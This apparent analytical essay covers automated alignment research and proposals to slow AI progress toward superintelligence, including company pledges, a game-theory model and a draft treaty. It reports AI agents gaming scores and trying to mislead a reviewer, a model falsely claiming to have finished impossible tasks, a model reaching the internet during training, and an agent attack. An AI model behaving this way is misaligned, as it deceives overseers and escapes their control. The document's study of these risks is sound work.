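If AI systems come to do most AI research, human alignment researchers may not be able to keep up. OpenAI's 2023 post described plans to use AI to help people evaluate the work of complex models, and later to suggest better alignment methods. In July 2023, the company set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and wanted the team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years.

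One of the team's experiments asked whether a weak supervisor can train a much stronger model. A model about as capable as GPT-2 labelled examples for GPT-4, much as people might one day have to supervise a system more capable than themselves. The team measured success as:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training with correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered two thirds of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. With the team's best method, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above its supervisor. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to alignment training.

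OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike complained that the company had put products ahead of safety. He moved to Anthropic, where researchers have since tested automated alignment research.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents' attempts to correct ten known failures in small open-weight models, including deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, checked its scores and tried again, sharing results with the other agents.

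Chen and colleagues scored each agent's method by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks. They used the geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on one of the benchmarks scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

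For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

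The comparison gave the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers had to submit their ideas untested, so they couldn't find and fix methods that damaged the model. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check for such damage and scored above zero. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation typically moved each score by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. The experiment is better evidence that agents can cheaply search through many methods than that they have better ideas than people.

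In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it raised the model's score in an automated alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This setup is closer to the real problem, in which a weaker system has to align its successor. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit measured only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to correct.

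Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of those agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but some tried to mislead the reviewer that checked their plans. The agents, the reviewer and the final check for cheating all ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so a blind spot they shared could have gone unnoticed.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that relying on AI agents to do alignment research could end in disaster even if no agent is scheming. Much alignment work has no clear test of success, and people judge it badly. Developers can't safely test whether a superintelligence is aligned by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then judge what the results mean for the real system. An AI agent that learns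 from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. They can produce more papers than anyone can review, make errors that no person would think to look for, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow. Later experiments usually expose mistakes in other sciences, but in alignment the first sign of one could be the release of a dangerous system. Current models already misreport their work when they can't do it. In 29% of attempts at impossible programming tasks in one test, GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished.

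Chen and colleagues respond by limiting what the agents do. People choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. If researchers judge methods by their benchmark results, an agent can't get a bad method accepted by arguing persuasively for it. This answers the objection for failures that researchers already know how to measure, but not for failures that nobody has discovered, and someone still has to judge whether a good score means a safe model. Chen and colleagues also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability once the important failures appear only in tasks that last for days, because each experiment will then take much longer.

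Bowkis and colleagues also suggest experiments based on their objections. One would test automated researchers on questions that experts can judge but beginners can't, to see which methods help beginners supervise them. In another, one team would hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team would look for them with AI help. If people could reliably find the planted errors, automated research would be easier to trust, though its real errors might differ from the planted ones.

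Conitzer objects to handing alignment over entirely to an automated process. He thinks such a process would be better than nothing if people were going to start recursive self-improvement anyway, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt. Chen and colleagues' division of labour avoids this objection as long as people keep choosing the goals and checking the results. Conitzer doubts that they could if the process became very fast or the judgements very complex. He points out that leading models have developed several new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he isn't sure anyone clearly foresaw them.

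## Slowing the step from AGI to superintelligence

Testing a model, fixing its flaws and checking the fixes all take time, and people will have less time for this work if AI speeds up its own development. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that a slower transition would be easier to make safe. By autumn 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies had publicly agreed that the pace was a problem, but they had promised much less than a slowdown.

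### What the extra time would be for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the fullest case for slowing down in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies must improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One of his reasons is that AI's growing role in building AI had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other is the attack on Hugging Face, which makes him worry that in 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

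Slowing down helps only if people use the time well. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, and studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, mostly without known harm. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

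Amodei would spend the time gained by slowing down on alignment, interpretability, testing, and "operational excellence", according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. The last of these presumably means making fewer mistakes in training and securing models. A few months could be enough to fix a known security hole, but researchers can't study flaws that appear only in the next generation of models until those models exist. They would therefore learn more from small increases in capability, with a long period of study after each one, than from one long pause followed by a large increase.

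### Stopping, slowing and prohibiting

A company can stop one training run to deal with a particular problem, as OpenAI did in September when a model in training reached the internet. Its rivals carry on, and the company resumes once the problem is fixed. A limit on the rate of progress applies to every new generation of models, so superintelligence would still arrive, but later. A ban would stop anyone from building it, permanently or until some condition is met.

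In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei proposes five principles for a law, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exception for safety work.

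Requiring each model to wait before working on its successor would limit the number of generations in a year. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four, a 60-day wait six, and Anthropic's 14-day wait 26. If each generation doubled the efficiency of AI research, efficiency could grow 16-fold in a year with the 90-day wait, 64-fold with the 60-day wait, and 67 million-fold with the 14-day wait. In practice, training time would prevent anything like the last figure, but a two-week wait would hardly slow models that could otherwise develop their successors quickly.

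The rule also has two gaps. Developers can use older models to continue the research during the waiting period, and the waiting period doesn't limit how much better each generation can be. Another of Amodei's principles partly covers the second gap. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises it as requiring companies to meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

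### A warning from 22 researchers

Twenty-two researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* on September 28. They include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), all of them wrote in a personal capacity.

The researchers calculate that full automation could make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. This assumes that returns to research effort stay at the central estimates they use, between 1.2 and 1.9, and that no other bottleneck appears.

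They see three kinds of risk. Dangers such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases could arrive faster than society can prepare for them or agree to avoid them. People could lose control of AI, because the less they take part in the research, the less chance and expertise they have to notice problems. Finally, checks on power could fail, because courts, rival states and boards of directors can restrain only people who can't vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre them.

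The researchers acknowledge that harder ideas, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that resist automation, and long training runs could slow progress. They have no direct evidence on how much slow processes would matter. An intelligence explosion might also have less effect than they fear. AI could become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before everything else, which would give society more time. It could also speed up safety research, and new technology might still have to wait for experiments, materials and permits.

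Their first priority for governments is to find out what is happening inside the companies. They suggest requiring companies to report how much research AI does, how fast AI is improving, and how they divide spending between staff and computing power. Governments could also place auditors inside companies. The second priority is to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, such as limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, the ability to pause particular work in a data centre, and methods to verify international agreements. The third is to prepare society with, for example, emergency plans, better medical defences, and safeguards that keep the government's own AI within the law.

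The researchers argue that governments have to prepare in advance to slow an intelligence explosion, because one would outpace normal lawmaking. They are not calling for a slowdown now. Starting with better information makes sense because it would be useful even if no explosion came, and it could settle some of the disputes about whether one is likely.

### What companies promised

Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

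Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to accept such evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. Keeping them from the public would do little about recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

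On September 29, the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its provisions include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its provisions concern how companies check their work, and a company could follow them all without slowing down.

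### What companies did

Anthropic had earlier moved in the opposite direction. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, describes another Anthropic pledge, to slow down only if every rival did the same.

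Companies paused some work during the summer and autumn, mostly in response to particular problems. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped training meant to prepare its latest models for release. That pause lasted two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. It stopped again for 11 days in September. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The companies acted on their concerns even though they lost time at the height of a race. But all the pauses were temporary, and none limited how fast the next generation of models could improve.

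Since October, Anthropic has gone somewhat further, delaying the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January. He calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also held back the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, Freedom Bunker reports.

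Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself which work counts as safety research and can ignore the 14-day wait. It kept selling new models in the meantime, releasing Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. But in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. This is good evidence that it postponed something, though not that the delay made the next model safer.

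Other critics doubt that the companies should set the pace at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can lead by example, and considers that example woefully inadequate. The embedded evaluators who have begun work at Anthropic could answer some doubts about the schedule if they were free to publish what they saw.

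### Conitzer's game

Anthropic's two conditional pledges follow the common reasoning that holding back achieves nothing if rivals will go ahead anyway. Conitzer uses game theory to ask when this is true. In the model, two companies or countries each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. Only the side that starts a process gains its benefit, which is set at 1, but each process does expected damage r to each side. For example, a 5% chance of losing something 30 times as valuable as the benefit makes r equal to 1.5.

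If both sides start, two separate processes might carry twice the risk of one, so the damage would add up. Or self-improving AI might either always end in disaster or never do so, in which case a second process would make no difference. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably in between. The table gives one side's payoff in each case, and the other side's payoffs mirror it.

| Your choice | Damage adds up, other side starts | Damage adds up, other side holds back | Damage doesn't add up, other side starts | Damage doesn't add up, other side holds back |
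|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 − 2r | 1 − r | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| Hold back | −r | 0 | −r | 0 |

Suppose damage adds up and r is 0.75. If the other side holds back, starting gives you 0.25 instead of 0. If the other side starts, starting too gives you −0.5 instead of −0.75. You do better by starting in both cases, and so does the other side, so you both end up with −0.5 when you could both have had 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it occurs whenever damage adds up and r is between 0.5 and 1.

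| Expected damage r | If damage adds up | If damage doesn't add up |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Both start, and both lose (Prisoner's Dilemma) | Both start, and both gain |
| Above 1 | Both hold back, whatever the other does | Each holds back if it expects the other to (Stag Hunt) |

Conitzer compares the last case to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and a candle in either flat would burn down the whole house if it is as flammable as they fear. Neither would light one if the other didn't. But if one neighbour is already burning candles, the other adds no danger by doing the same, and may as well enjoy them. Conitzer thinks the neighbours could end up in this absurd position through habit, if they had always lit tiny candles safely and one day could buy only large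 ones.

How much two sides need to trust each other before holding back depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. In the Stag Hunt, holding back is the better choice if the probability that the other side also holds back is greater than 1/r, where r rises with the perceived danger. If r is 1.5, each side must be more than 67% sure that the other will hold back. If r is 10, it needs to be only a little over 10% sure. Inspections help by raising that confidence, and evidence of danger helps by lowering the confidence required.

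In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gains by starting even if it is certain the other won't, so trust isn't enough and an agreement needs penalties. At an r of 0.75, a penalty worth more than a quarter of the benefit would make holding back the better choice.

The two sides may also disagree about the danger. If one estimates r at 0.75 and the other at 1.5, the more optimistic side starts in either version of the game. The more worried side still holds back if damage adds up, but starts too if it doesn't, because it would suffer the disaster anyway. One optimistic developer could therefore draw in others who think the project is a mistake.

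The game greatly simplifies the real situation, with only two players who choose once and can't start slowly or wait a year. The boundary between ordinary AI-assisted research and recursive self-improvement is also blurred, though Conitzer points out that people could sharpen it by agreeing on a red line. The hardest part is estimating r. At an event in October 2026, he and others tried to list the conditions under which starting would make sense. Their suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to ensuring that AI wouldn't send out probes and take over most of the universe. He concludes that people don't yet understand the risks well enough to call the process safe.

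### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues want a prohibition. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and argue that a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. If only the United States and China stopped, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up.

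Their draft agreement of November 2025 would have those two countries lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone can use to train a model. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing AI, but companies could not train new models on the scale of recent ones.

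To enforce this, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and send inspectors to data centres. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Enforcement is feasible because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them.

Limits on computation would become less effective as algorithms improved. If efficiency kept tripling every year, in five years a training run at the legal limit could achieve as much as one 243 times larger does today. The draft therefore also bans some AI research, which is much harder to police because people can develop ideas without a data centre. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this ban.

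The agreement is meant to take effect before AGI can automate AI research, so it would block the step to AGI as well as the step from AGI to superintelligence. It could last for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that it would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it doesn't exist. But tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Common Dreams reports that Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have proposed a law against superintelligent AI in the US Congress, but a national law would not bind other countries.

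China is the most important of those countries, and Rendall and colleagues offer some reason for hope about it. They argue that it does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but that an American race could provoke it to start. A race could also lead to war, since AI is harder to count than missiles and both sides might believe they were ahead. The same difficulty would make it hard to verify that a rival was keeping to an agreement about capabilities, so the draft relies on counting chips instead.

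### Objections to slowing down

Delaying superintelligence could also mean that people die whom it would have saved. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose superintelligence would prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. Then 30 million people would die because of a one-year delay. But if that year reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save, on average, 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today. By this crude measure, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least about 0.4 points. Counting future generations would make the case for waiting much stronger, but a year without progress on safety would have no benefit to offset the deaths.

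A slowdown also gives someone the power to decide who may proceed. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of an AI video company, who objects that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials in charge of the limits. He also expects large companies to write the rules in their own favour. The 22 researchers also warn that a government could use badly designed rules to hold back every company except one it favours.

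A pause in training could make the next step larger if companies kept buying chips. At the growth rates Genewein and colleagues use, the computing power available would rise nearly fourfold a year, or about 14-fold over two years. When training resumed, developers could make a much bigger jump than any before. The draft treaty avoids this by controlling chips, but a ban on training alone would not.

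The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals will continue. Amodei rejects a full stop partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. A country with a nine-month lead could spend three months of it on safety and still be ahead. But Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he hopes to gain a year or two by slowing down. That would use up the lead unless China also slowed down or export controls held it back.
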